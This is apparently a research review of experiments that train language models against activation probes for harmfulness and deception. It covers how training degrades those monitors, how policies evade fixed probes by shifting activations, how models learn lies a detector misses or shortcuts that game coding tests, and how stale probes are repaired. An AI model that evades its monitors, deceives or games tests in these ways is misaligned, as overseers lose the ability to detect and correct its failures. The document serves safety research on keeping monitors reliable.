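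Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. A lenient probe that lets every permitted request through but flags only 14% of forbidden ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.57, and so does a far too strict probe that flags every forbidden request and 86% of permitted ones. Leniency is more likely here because the penalty pushes scores down, but Fel and colleagues don't report the two error rates. The original probe might also still rank requests fairly well, with scores that have moved past its threshold. The smaller drop from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 is ambiguous in the same way.

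### A larger frozen reader

The frozen reader in Countdown had almost four times as many parameters as the policy, so comparing it with the detached score also means comparing two models. This matters most for the chess results. Fel and colleagues tested the trained policies, without further training, on 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the best move. Ordinary GRPO policies opened the file 99% of the time, while policies trained with any of the penalties opened it at most 0.4% of the time. The honest solution rate was 71% with the frozen reader and 48–60% with scores from the policy's own activations.

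Fel and colleagues cite the frozen reader's result as a reason to use frozen scoring in their next experiment. They call it "frozen-base" scoring, although the reader wasn't the policy's base model. A larger model may recognise cheating better whether or not it is frozen. To find out whether freezing helped, they would have needed to test a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

The larger reader is still a useful control for the monitor. In those runs, the reward never came from the policy's own activations, so nothing trained the policy against its original probe. The probe got worse anyway, presumably because learning the task changed the layers the probe read. In the detached runs, the reward did come from the policy's activations, and the original probe ended in the same range, so using a detached score seems to have done little additional damage.

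The pressure on the probe may also have been fairly weak for much of the run. Fel and colleagues reduced λ when the rewards in a group were similar and set it to zero when they were all equal, so the penalty would have become small once nearly every run solved the puzzle. This makes the test milder than one would expect from 150 updates. It applied to all three versions, so it doesn't explain why the attached score did more damage.

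### Harmlessness as the whole reward

In Countdown, the policy also earned a reward for solving puzzles. In the second experiment, the reward came entirely from a harmfulness score. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Both models readily answered dangerous requests.

The attached condition was a rerun of a method from Libon and colleagues' *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trains a model by sending gradients through probes for harmfulness. The probe gives each token a score z, where a positive score means harmful, and the loss for that token is

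max(0, 1 + z)

The loss is zero when z is −1 or lower. The policy can lower the loss by writing harmless text or by producing different activations for harmful text. Fel and colleagues refitted the probe after every update, as Libon and colleagues had.

The detached condition turned harm scores into a cost for each token:

G_t = Σ_k γ^k z_{t+k}

The sum runs over the harm scores from token t onwards, with later tokens counting for less. Training makes tokens with a high sum less probable, but no gradient passes through the scores. The scores came from a difference of means between harmful and safe answers. In one version, Fel and colleagues measured this difference on the current policy and updated it after every step. In the other, they used a frozen copy of the original model, so the frozen reader and the policy started from the same weights, unlike in Countdown.

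A separate penalty in all these runs discouraged the policies from moving too far from the original model. Fel and colleagues chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's performance on standard benchmarks and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. The first two columns of results come from prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Harmfulness is the average rating from StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, on a scale from 0 to 1.

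| Model and source of the training signal | Harmfulness | New safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, detached score on the policy | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
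| Llama, detached score on the policy | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

With the attached probe, the original monitor dropped to 0.64 on Mistral and almost to chance on Llama. With the detached score and the frozen copy, it lost only 0.02 or 0.03, and the two methods gave the same results to two decimal places on each model.

This doesn't contradict the original study, which reported AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for newly fitted harmfulness probes. In the rerun, new probes reached 0.84–0.86 after 50 updates. A developer who refits the probe would see little change in either study, but keeping the old probe would leave them with a much worse monitor.

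### Was it the gradient?

The table alone can't isolate the gradient's effect. The attached condition used a probe and the other conditions used a difference of means, so the direction could also have affected the result. Fel and colleagues therefore made narrower comparisons.

One comparison used the same kind of probe both with the gradient flowing through it and with its score serving only as a reward. When the gradient flowed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.58–0.64 after 50 updates, whether or not the training probe was refitted along the way. When the score was only a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. The choice between a probe and a difference of means therefore can't explain the damage.

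In another comparison, Fel and colleagues started with a loss computed on the frozen copy, which reached the policy only through the policy's token probabilities. They then added the original probe's loss on the policy's own activations, with the gradient attached, so a gradient also flowed through the scored activations.

| Model | Original probe's AUROC without the added gradient | With the added gradient |
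|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.84 | 0.74 |

This control isn't perfect, because the added loss increases the total pressure on the policy as well as opening a new path for the gradient. But with gradients attached, the original probe did badly at every strength tested, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.74. With the frozen copy, its AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86. The two ranges don't overlap, so an unlucky choice of strength probably doesn't explain the difference.

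The large reduction in harmfulness is explained instead by the choice of reader. Fel and colleagues compared several readers on the frozen copy, and the difference of means worked much better than the probes. They tested this with prefilled answers, where the evaluator writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the policy has to continue. Harmfulness was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama with the difference of means, and between 0.31 and 0.44 with the other readers.

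Fel and colleagues think a difference of means makes a better training target than a probe because the two capture different things. A probe uses whatever combination of activations best separates harmful from safe text, including activations that only help to cancel out noise. A difference of means captures how activations shift on average between safe and harmful text. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They suggest that most of the extra safety came from the choice of direction, while stopping the gradient preserved the monitor.

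### The cost in refusals

The less harmful policies also refused more safe requests. Three of the four detached and frozen checkpoints in the table answered exactly 80% of the safe prompts used for selection, the minimum allowed. On new safe prompts, three of the four answered less than 80%. With the frozen copy, the share Mistral answered fell from 91% to 67%, while Llama's fell by only 8 percentage points. Fel and colleagues describe the change as "a few more refusals", which understates the drop for Mistral.

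The attached method also had this trade-off when applied strongly enough. At the strength used in the original study, harmfulness fell to 0.05–0.07 after 50 updates, but the policies answered only 36–52% of safe prompts. With an attached probe that was never refitted, harmfulness stalled at 0.53–0.62.

Tuning may also have favoured Goodfire's method. Fel and colleagues varied only the strength of the loss for the attached probe, but for their own rewards they varied the strength, the number of answers per prompt and the discount γ. Picking the best result from more settings gives a method more chances to look good on the tests used for selection. When the discount made a token's penalty reflect harm over the next 1 to 10 tokens, median harmfulness was 0.02–0.07. It was 0.09–0.19 when the penalty reflected harm about 100 tokens ahead, because the opening words were then penalised for harm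 that came much later.

Extra tuning can't easily explain the results for the monitor. The original probe did about equally well at every discount, and the gap between attached and frozen scoring held across the range of strengths.

### What happened over longer runs

Attached training eventually made the original probe perform worse than chance. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, which means that given one harmful and one safe answer, it would rate the safe one as more harmful 70% of the time.

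New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers. More complex probes scored only 0.02–0.04 higher, and their advantage was about the same on a control policy trained without a penalty for harm. The policy had therefore changed how it encoded harmfulness, but the new encoding was no harder to read with a linear probe.

Using an original probe at a different layer wouldn't have solved the problem. The loss was applied at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards. The gradient from layer 19 passes back through the earlier layers, and changes to those layers affect the input to all the later ones.

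Fel and colleagues also found that attached training made the activations larger. Their training procedure excluded from the loss any token whose activations were more than twice the normal size, so the loss could fall because activations had grown past this limit. In the long attached run, they tracked only tokens below the limit, so the AUROC of 0.30 doesn't cover all of the text.

With the frozen copy, the original probe performed much better. Its AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the policies became nearly useless for many requests. They answered harmful prompts with moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the 256-token limit, and they answered only 40% of safe prompts on Mistral and 58% on Llama. In one answer, the Mistral policy began by saying that it was not a lawyer and that it strongly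 condemned any illegal activities.

Attached training also degraded the text. When asked for a defamatory article, the attached Mistral policy produced word fragments followed by a string of commas and the letter s.

The frozen copy correctly gave these answers low harm scores, because the text was harmless. But the reward left out everything else a good answer needs. Freezing a reader can keep its judgments consistent, but it doesn't add those missing criteria to the reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model was meant to preserve useful behaviour, but it was too weak over these longer runs.

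### Why detaching did as well as freezing

The frozen copy's scores for saved text couldn't change, but the AUROCs in the tables are for the original probe on the trained policy. The drop from 0.87 to 0.84 or 0.85 in the frozen-copy runs is therefore a side effect of training the policy. Runs with a detached score on the policy's own activations have the same side effect, and the reader also changes as the policy trains. The original probe did just as well in those runs, so the changing reader caused no measurable extra harm. Most of the damage in the attached runs came from the part of the gradient that changes the score of text the policy has already written, and both detaching and freezing remove that part.

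With the frozen copy, the direction of the difference of means also turned by about 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84. This can happen if training adds a new difference between harmful and safe text without removing the old one. Suppose the two kinds of text initially differ by 1 unit along the coordinate that the probe reads. If training adds a difference of 1.2 units along another coordinate, the difference of means turns by 50 degrees, but the probe ranks the texts exactly as before.

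Detaching takes only one extra instruction in the code, while a frozen copy needs more memory and has to process every answer again. These results suggest that detaching may be enough for a short run with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model.

They don't show that detaching is enough in general. Chen and Pan also detached the reward, but their image judge still lost much of its ability to discriminate when it shared the policy's changing weights, so the policy's updates evidently had much larger side effects there.

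Similar damage may occur in language models that train without any penalty from a probe. The blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) cites a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of training against deception probes, in which ordinary training on a coding task reduced the AUROC of probes for deception in other domains from 0.991 to 0.376. Detaching the probe's score couldn't have prevented this drop, because the training didn't use a score.

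Run length also matters, because small changes in a detached reader can accumulate. Fel and colleagues' long harmfulness runs compare attached probes with the frozen copy, but don't include a detached score on the changing policy. The evidence that detaching closely matches freezing therefore comes from 50 updates on harmfulness and 150 on Countdown. The harmfulness updates used 32 prompts each, or 1,600 in total, which is very little training.

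### Saved texts and the policy's own failures

The researchers measured all of these AUROCs and balanced accuracies on saved texts. The original model wrote the texts for Countdown, and the harmfulness experiment used 1,000 answers from BeaverTails, an existing dataset. In each experiment, the researchers ran every trained policy on the same texts and applied the probes to its activations.

This makes the comparison of attached and detached training fair, because only a change in the activations can alter the original probe's results.

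But a developer wants the monitor to catch the trained policy's failures, which may look different from those in the saved texts. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 700 of 1,000 requests, and the probe flags 630 of them. The developer uses the probe as a detached reward, and training eliminates exactly the 630 flagged answers. The policy now gives 70 harmful answers, and the probe flags none of them. The probe still flags 630 of the original 700, so a test on the saved texts would show no change.

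Real training wouldn't divide the answers so neatly, but any reward from a probe pushes in this direction, whether or not the reader is frozen. We can't tell from the tests on saved texts how strong the effect was.

The evidence is therefore stronger against attached scores than for the alternatives. A developer shouldn't trust a probe with new harmful answers if it can no longer detect familiar ones, but detecting familiar ones doesn't show that it will also detect new ones.

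StrongREJECT rated the answers independently of the internal score, and its ratings fell almost to zero with both the detached score and the frozen copy. The policies therefore hadn't just replaced obvious harm with harm that the internal score failed to detect, unless StrongREJECT failed to detect it too. In Countdown, software can record whether a policy opens the forbidden file, so that measurement is even less prone to error.

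This success makes the remaining failures hard to study. The frozen copy reduced harmfulness on JailbreakBench, another set of dangerous requests, to 0.01. Over 100 prompts, that average equals about one fully harmful answer, which is far too few to estimate an AUROC. On the chess puzzles, a cheating rate of 0.4% is about two cases out of 512. To test the monitor on the policy's own failures, researchers would need many more prompts, attacks that make the policy misbehave, or checkpoints from earlier in training.

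Fel and colleagues also leave open whether the original probe became more lenient in the detached and frozen runs, which could have happened while its AUROC stayed at 0.84. They could have checked by reporting how many of the saved harmful answers fell below the original threshold before and after training.

### How far to trust the results

The Countdown results average three seeds, but the harmfulness experiment used one seed per setting. If half of the 1,000 saved answers were harmful, sampling error in an AUROC near 0.85 would be about 0.01, even without variation between training runs. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 could therefore be noise, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect a small advantage for freezing over detaching.

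The damage from attached scores is much larger than this, and it appeared in three models, two tasks and many settings. More seeds would probably not reverse it, although they might change its size considerably.

All the policies were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the harmfulness runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A larger model with more training might find other ways to satisfy a probe, or its ordinary training might disturb the probe more. Fel and colleagues say that longer training can damage the original monitor even with a frozen scorer, and that it is an open question whether their mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models.

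Goodfire's financial interest in training on internal signals is relevant to this paper too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and, at the same time, announced a research programme on shaping what models learn. This paper supports that programme, and the method that damaged the monitor most came from another group.

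The comparison is more credible because Fel and colleagues published their code, thanked Lena Libon, who worked on the original method, for reading the paper, and described the useless answers their own method produced in long runs. None of this replaces an independent replication. The most useful one would run detached and frozen scores from the same starting model for at least 400 updates, with several seeds, and test the original probe on both saved answers and new failures.

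## Fixed probes, refitted probes and representation drift

Goodfire's attached runs repeated a method that had looked more promising in its original study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. In September 2026, Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen trained language models with a probe's score as the only safety signal. The models remained fairly harmful when the probe stayed fixed, but harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers refitted it after every update. After this training with refitting, a new probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless text.

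They used the same Mistral and altered Llama models as Goodfire's rerun, and added Qwen3-14B to study honesty. In each update, the policy answered 16 prompts, half of them meant to draw out the unwanted behaviour. As in Goodfire's attached runs, the loss was max(0, 1 + z) for each answer token, where z is the probe's score, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training lasted 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

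The harmfulness probe learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. After that, the researchers treated it in one of three ways:

- **Fixed:** the probe's weights never changed.
- **Updated:** after each policy update, the current policy processed the same 1,500 labelled answers again, and the probe continued training on the new activations.
- **Retrained:** the same, except that a new probe started from scratch each time.

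They also tried 16 nonlinear probes together, any one of which could flag a token. The table gives average harmfulness on 40 dangerous requests, using StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and probe | Before training | Fixed | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
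| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With only 40 requests, the differences between updating and retraining could easily be noise. The difference between keeping the probe fixed and refitting it is much larger and appears in every row.

The safer models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a dish it called a "bomb". Others wrote placeholders or broken text. The change was also easy to undo. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of one Llama policy from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama model, which has standard safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

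### Where training can stop

This method's update differentiates the scores of answers the policy has already written. It therefore includes the score term of the gradient but not the policy-gradient term, which would make better-scoring answers more probable. The policy's behaviour changes only because training alters the activations that later layers use to produce words.

Once every token scores −1 or lower, the probe's part of the loss is zero and stops pushing. What the policy learns thus depends on which changes get it to zero. Suppose half the tokens come from harmful text and score 1.5, and the other half come from harmless text and score −1.5:

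| Change in the policy | Probe | Score of harmful text | Score of harmless text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| All activations shift, lowering every score by 2.5 | Fixed | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| The same shift | Refitted | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| The two kinds of text become indistinguishable | Refitted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The policy writes only harmless text | Refitted | None written | −1.5 | 0 |

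A policy can evade a fixed probe by shifting all its representations uniformly, and still write harmful text. This is close to what happened. The loss from the fixed probes fell to zero while harmfulness on a separate set of prompts stayed above 0.40. With the linear probe, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the probe classified the harmful ones as harmless too, although the two groups remained separable.

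A uniform shift alone would leave the old probe's AUROC unchanged. In the rerun by Fel and colleagues, the AUROC fell to about 0.6, so the change there must have included more than a uniform shift.

A refitted probe moves its boundary along with the activations, so shifting the activations alone doesn't satisfy the training objective. This creates pressure to keep changing them until the words change too, which may be why so much of the resulting text was broken. By the end of training, some refitted probes pointed almost 90 degrees away from the original.

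A frozen reader rules out the shift, because the policy can't change the activations that the reader computes for a given text. But a developer couldn't just put a frozen copy into this method, because no gradient would pass from the copy's score back into the policy. The developer would have to use policy gradients instead, as Goodfire did.

### What the new probes could detect

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the policies. These probes detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the original Llama. For a given model and type of training probe, whether the training probe was fixed, updated or retrained changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01. Although the fixed probes failed as training signals, training with them hadn't made harmfulness harder for a new probe to detect.

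These figures slightly overstate performance because each comes from the layer that did best on the test examples. Like the AUROCs in Goodfire's rerun, they were measured on saved texts, not on the trained policy's own answers.

The researchers measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B was honest on 47% of the prompts before training, and on 63% after training with one linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. The researchers updated the probes in all these runs, so the results don't show whether fixed probes would have failed here too. The researchers also chose each checkpoint by its score on the same 100 prompts, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts.

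New probes for dishonesty had AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 on the kind of examples used to train them, but only 0.69–0.72 on MASK, compared with 0.73 before training. Training made the monitor only slightly worse, but it was already weak on the prompts where honesty improved.

### Probe penalties without a gradient

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the policy-gradient term without the score term in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) by using a deception probe's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning.

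The penalty is a detached score, so it only scales the gradient of each attempt's text and puts no direct pressure on the model to write the same text with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient methods with detached rewards, which include the usual ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. The proof doesn't rule out side effects on the activations.

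The main environment asks a model to write a short Python function and lets it see the test that will score the function. A penalty on length means that the best-paid solution simply returns the answer the test expects. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The policy stays honest and writes a real solution.
- The policy deceives with text that gets a low score even when the original model reads it. They call this an obfuscated policy.
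- The policy deceives with text that would have triggered the probe before training but no longer does, because the network has changed. They call this obfuscated activations.

A developer can tell the last two apart by running the deceptive text through the original model. A frozen reader protects only against obfuscated activations.

Raising both the probe penalty and the penalty for moving away from the starting model made honest policies much more likely. The first penalty lowers the reward for deception that the probe detects. The second discourages both the shortcut and the unusual text that escapes the probe, because the starting model was honest and would rarely have written either. With both penalties high enough, the policies passed as many tests as policies trained with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

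### Drift without any penalty

The drop in AUROC mentioned earlier, after ordinary training on a coding task, occurred in this Python environment. Without a probe penalty, probes trained on other kinds of deception ended with AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding the penalty didn't increase the drift.

A new probe trained on examples from the coding task reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the model still encoded whether it had used the shortcut. But it no longer encoded the shortcut as a case of deception. The model also called such shortcuts acceptable in 45–65% of its responses, up from 10–40%, which suggests that its evaluation of them had changed.

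This kind of drift is harder to repair than a shift or a rotation. The results from 0.38 to 0.66 include probes that the researchers fitted after training, again on other kinds of deception. Refitting on the old examples therefore didn't restore the monitor. Restoring it required labelled examples of the new failure.

Another experiment suggests that a reward can sometimes steer the drift. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe, without passing gradients through the probe. About 30% of the gain in evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so that part came from changed activations. This is compatible with the proof. If a policy change happens to shift activations so that the probe's score falls, the resulting answers earn more reward and training reinforces the change. Unlike the models in the Python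 environment, these models had no honest way to earn the reward, so the pressure to evade the probe was probably stronger.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a property harder to read. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers. The AUROC of a probe for correctness rose from about 0.91 before training to 0.98 after, and probes trained on either checkpoint had AUROCs of at least 0.95 on the other. That may be because the reward depended on the same property the probe measured. When the project used the probe itself as the reward, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 percentage points. The model and the project are small, so this is weak evidence about larger systems, but it shows that drift isn't inevitable.

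### How good the detector has to be

A policy can be obfuscated only if the detector misses some of its failures. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied how many the detector missed. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. The detector, a linear probe on the original model's activations, helped label the training data, but its scores never supplied a gradient.

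A truthful response was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. Telling the truth should therefore be the better choice for a policy that couldn't predict which lies would escape detection, even with a fairly poor detector.

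The policies trained with GRPO did much worse than that. When the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, the trained policies lied in more than 85% of their responses. The calculation fails because it assumes the policy's lies are like those in the dataset. If a policy learns to tell lies that the detector catches only 10% of the time, each lie is worth 1.7 on average.

The detection threshold alone could determine whether training led to honest policies. When the researchers allowed the detector to flag 0.1% of truthful responses, it caught about 68% of lies. When they allowed 1%, it caught about 91%, and GRPO produced mostly honest policies. The AUROC was the same in both cases because only the threshold had changed. A developer who strictly limits false alarms may therefore make a usable training signal harmful.

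The penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered most when the detection rate was lower. At around 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of responses were undetected lies. At 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Another method, DPO, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It learns from fixed pairs of responses instead of the policy's own attempts, so the policy has less opportunity to discover which lies go undetected.

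The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so it was frozen and supplied no gradient, yet most of the policies trained with the weaker setting still became deceptive. The detector was still partly useful. In one run where 93% of responses were lies, nearly all the lies scored below the threshold, but many scored well above the truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also caused more false alarms.

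Detection rates don't transfer reliably between tasks. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on programming problems in every run, and did better than a perfect monitor artificially weakened to 90% accuracy. The kinds of failure a detector misses, and how easily the policy can find them, probably matter as much as how many it misses.

### How quickly probes go out of date

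Developers also change models after the main training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, before and after 12 kinds of routine update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe.

Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA or QLoRA, which trains LoRA weights on top of a quantized model.

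| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve what the network computes, so it makes sense that it did little damage. The percentages cover 2,520 tests, but many of these repeat the same model and update with a different layer or a slightly different probe, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent tests.

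The task mattered nearly as much as the update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The probes for unsafe requests stayed fairly stable even when the update trained the model's refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its probe less accurate.

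AUROC can also understate the damage that would occur in use. The median harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the median share of harmful requests that the probes detected fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan compares models before and after an update, so his results don't show how fast the probes declined. The clearest figure on speed comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), where probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. That figure is a poor guide to timing in other models, because training steps vary in size. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness policies, for instance, completed only 50 updates in the main comparison.

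Other measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes activations gradually. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks which features from a fixed dictionary are active in a model. The overlap with the original set, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. If the sets were equally large, about 83% of the original features were still active at the end. The drift was several times larger near the output than in the early layers, so a probe on an earlier layer might last longer. Using an earlier layer wouldn't necessarily help with attached training, which damaged Goodfire's original probes from about layer 6 onwards.

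In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the direction that separated two groups of tasks turned during GRPO until its cosine with the original direction averaged about 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. An old probe may still rank cases correctly after a turn of that size, as in the earlier example of a 60-degree rotation, so a developer can't tell from the angle alone whether the probe has failed. Testing the probe on saved, labelled texts after each substantial update would be more informative.

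A developer with many monitors to check could start with those most likely to have failed. Duan trained a model to predict the damage using information available before the update. For kinds of update it had never seen, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup. Its advantage was small for a new language model, so developers can use it to decide which monitors to check first, but not to replace the checks.

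### Repair without labels

A stale probe often needs only a translation from the new activations to the old ones. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations z′ into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then scores

s = v · (Az′) + c

This requires the old model or a record of its activations, but nobody has to decide which texts are harmful. In the earlier example, training moved the working patches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and A would move them back.

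Duan tried this on 216 combinations of probe and update, of which 105 didn't need repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was undemanding, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the recoveries were nearly complete. For personal information, the best AUROCs after realignment were 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched texts failed badly, so the improvement depended on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

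He also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated. The test couldn't have shown otherwise, because it measured repairs by AUROC, which recalibration normally doesn't change.

Realignment also restored the probes in all nine cases tested in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. None of these tests used a policy that had trained against the probe. Adding a constant to the map could undo a uniform shift like the one that defeated the fixed probes of Libon and colleagues, but it might not help with the Python policies. Those policies had come to encode a particular kind of deception differently, and a map fitted to ordinary text could easily fail to capture the change.

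Sometimes training removes the information a probe reads, so refitting the probe can't fully restore its accuracy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a training objective that rewarded activations for resembling a reconstruction of themselves. Training on this objective removed information that the reconstruction couldn't recover, and new probes lost accuracy too.

### The case for and against refitting

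The dispute is about refitting a probe that also supplies the training signal. Refitting a probe only to monitor a finished policy puts no optimization pressure on that policy.

The case for refitting rests mainly on the harmfulness results. When gradients pass through the probe, a fixed probe soon stops being informative, and it was refitting that made the method work. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, favours research on training with internal signals, but in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) he considers regular refitting one of the more worrying ways to use probes. His worry is the one mentioned earlier, that a policy can escape a regularly refitted probe only by becoming hard to probe at all.

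One commenter on Nanda's post questions whether that follows. If a new linear probe can still read a policy's activations after they have changed, the policy may just tend to change in ways that linear probes can follow. Refitting again would then be no more dangerous than the first time. Nanda answers that repeated refitting adds up to much more pressure on the activations' readability.

The worked example supports part of each position. Making harmful and harmless text indistinguishable lowers the loss from 1.25 to 1, so the incentive that worries Nanda exists. (A probe that can't separate the texts does equally well with any constant score between −1 and 1, so the loss could be anywhere from 0 to 2.) But writing harmless text lowers the loss to 0. Which one a policy learns depends on how hard each is to reach, and the example doesn't show that.

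The experiments so far show little of the damage Nanda predicts. New probes did about equally well on policies trained against fixed and refitted probes, although some later layers became harder to read when Libon and colleagues retrained the probe from scratch each time. Fifty updates are too few to rule out a slow effect.

Refitting the probe helps less if the probe supplies only a reward. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained their probes periodically during reinforcement learning, which made little difference to how often the policies were honest. That fits their account of the gradient, since a refitted probe has less to correct when the policy isn't under direct pressure to change its activations.

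Libon and colleagues refitted the probe on the original labelled answers, so they needed no new labels and the policy had no influence over the data. The probe could follow changes in how the policy encoded those answers, but it couldn't learn about new kinds of harmful answer. To cover those, a developer has to label the policy's latest outputs.

| What the developer does | New labels needed | Can follow drift | Can learn new kinds of failure | Policy supplies the examples |
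|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original probe | No | No | No | No |
| Realigns it using unlabelled text | No | Usually | No | Only if the text is the policy's |
| Refits it on saved, labelled texts | No | Usually | No | No |
| Refits it on the policy's latest outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Collecting new labels takes more work as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. If 2% of its outputs are failures, finding 200 of them in a random sample means checking about 10,000 outputs. Checking only the outputs that the probe flags would take much less work, but it would leave the failures the probe misses unlabeled, so the refitted probe would tend to miss the same kinds of failure. Using the monitor's own outputs as labels, as Chen and Pan did with their image judge, takes even less work but has the same weakness.

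Even with correct labels, refitting on the latest outputs lets the policy determine what the probe learns. If the policy stops making an obvious kind of mistake, the new data will contain no examples of it, and the refitted probe may no longer detect it. Later training could then bring the mistake back without the monitor flagging it. Including the saved texts in the refitting data guards against this, much as the gold examples did for Cohere's verifier, but the developer would need to hold some of them out to test whether the refitted probe still recognises such mistakes.
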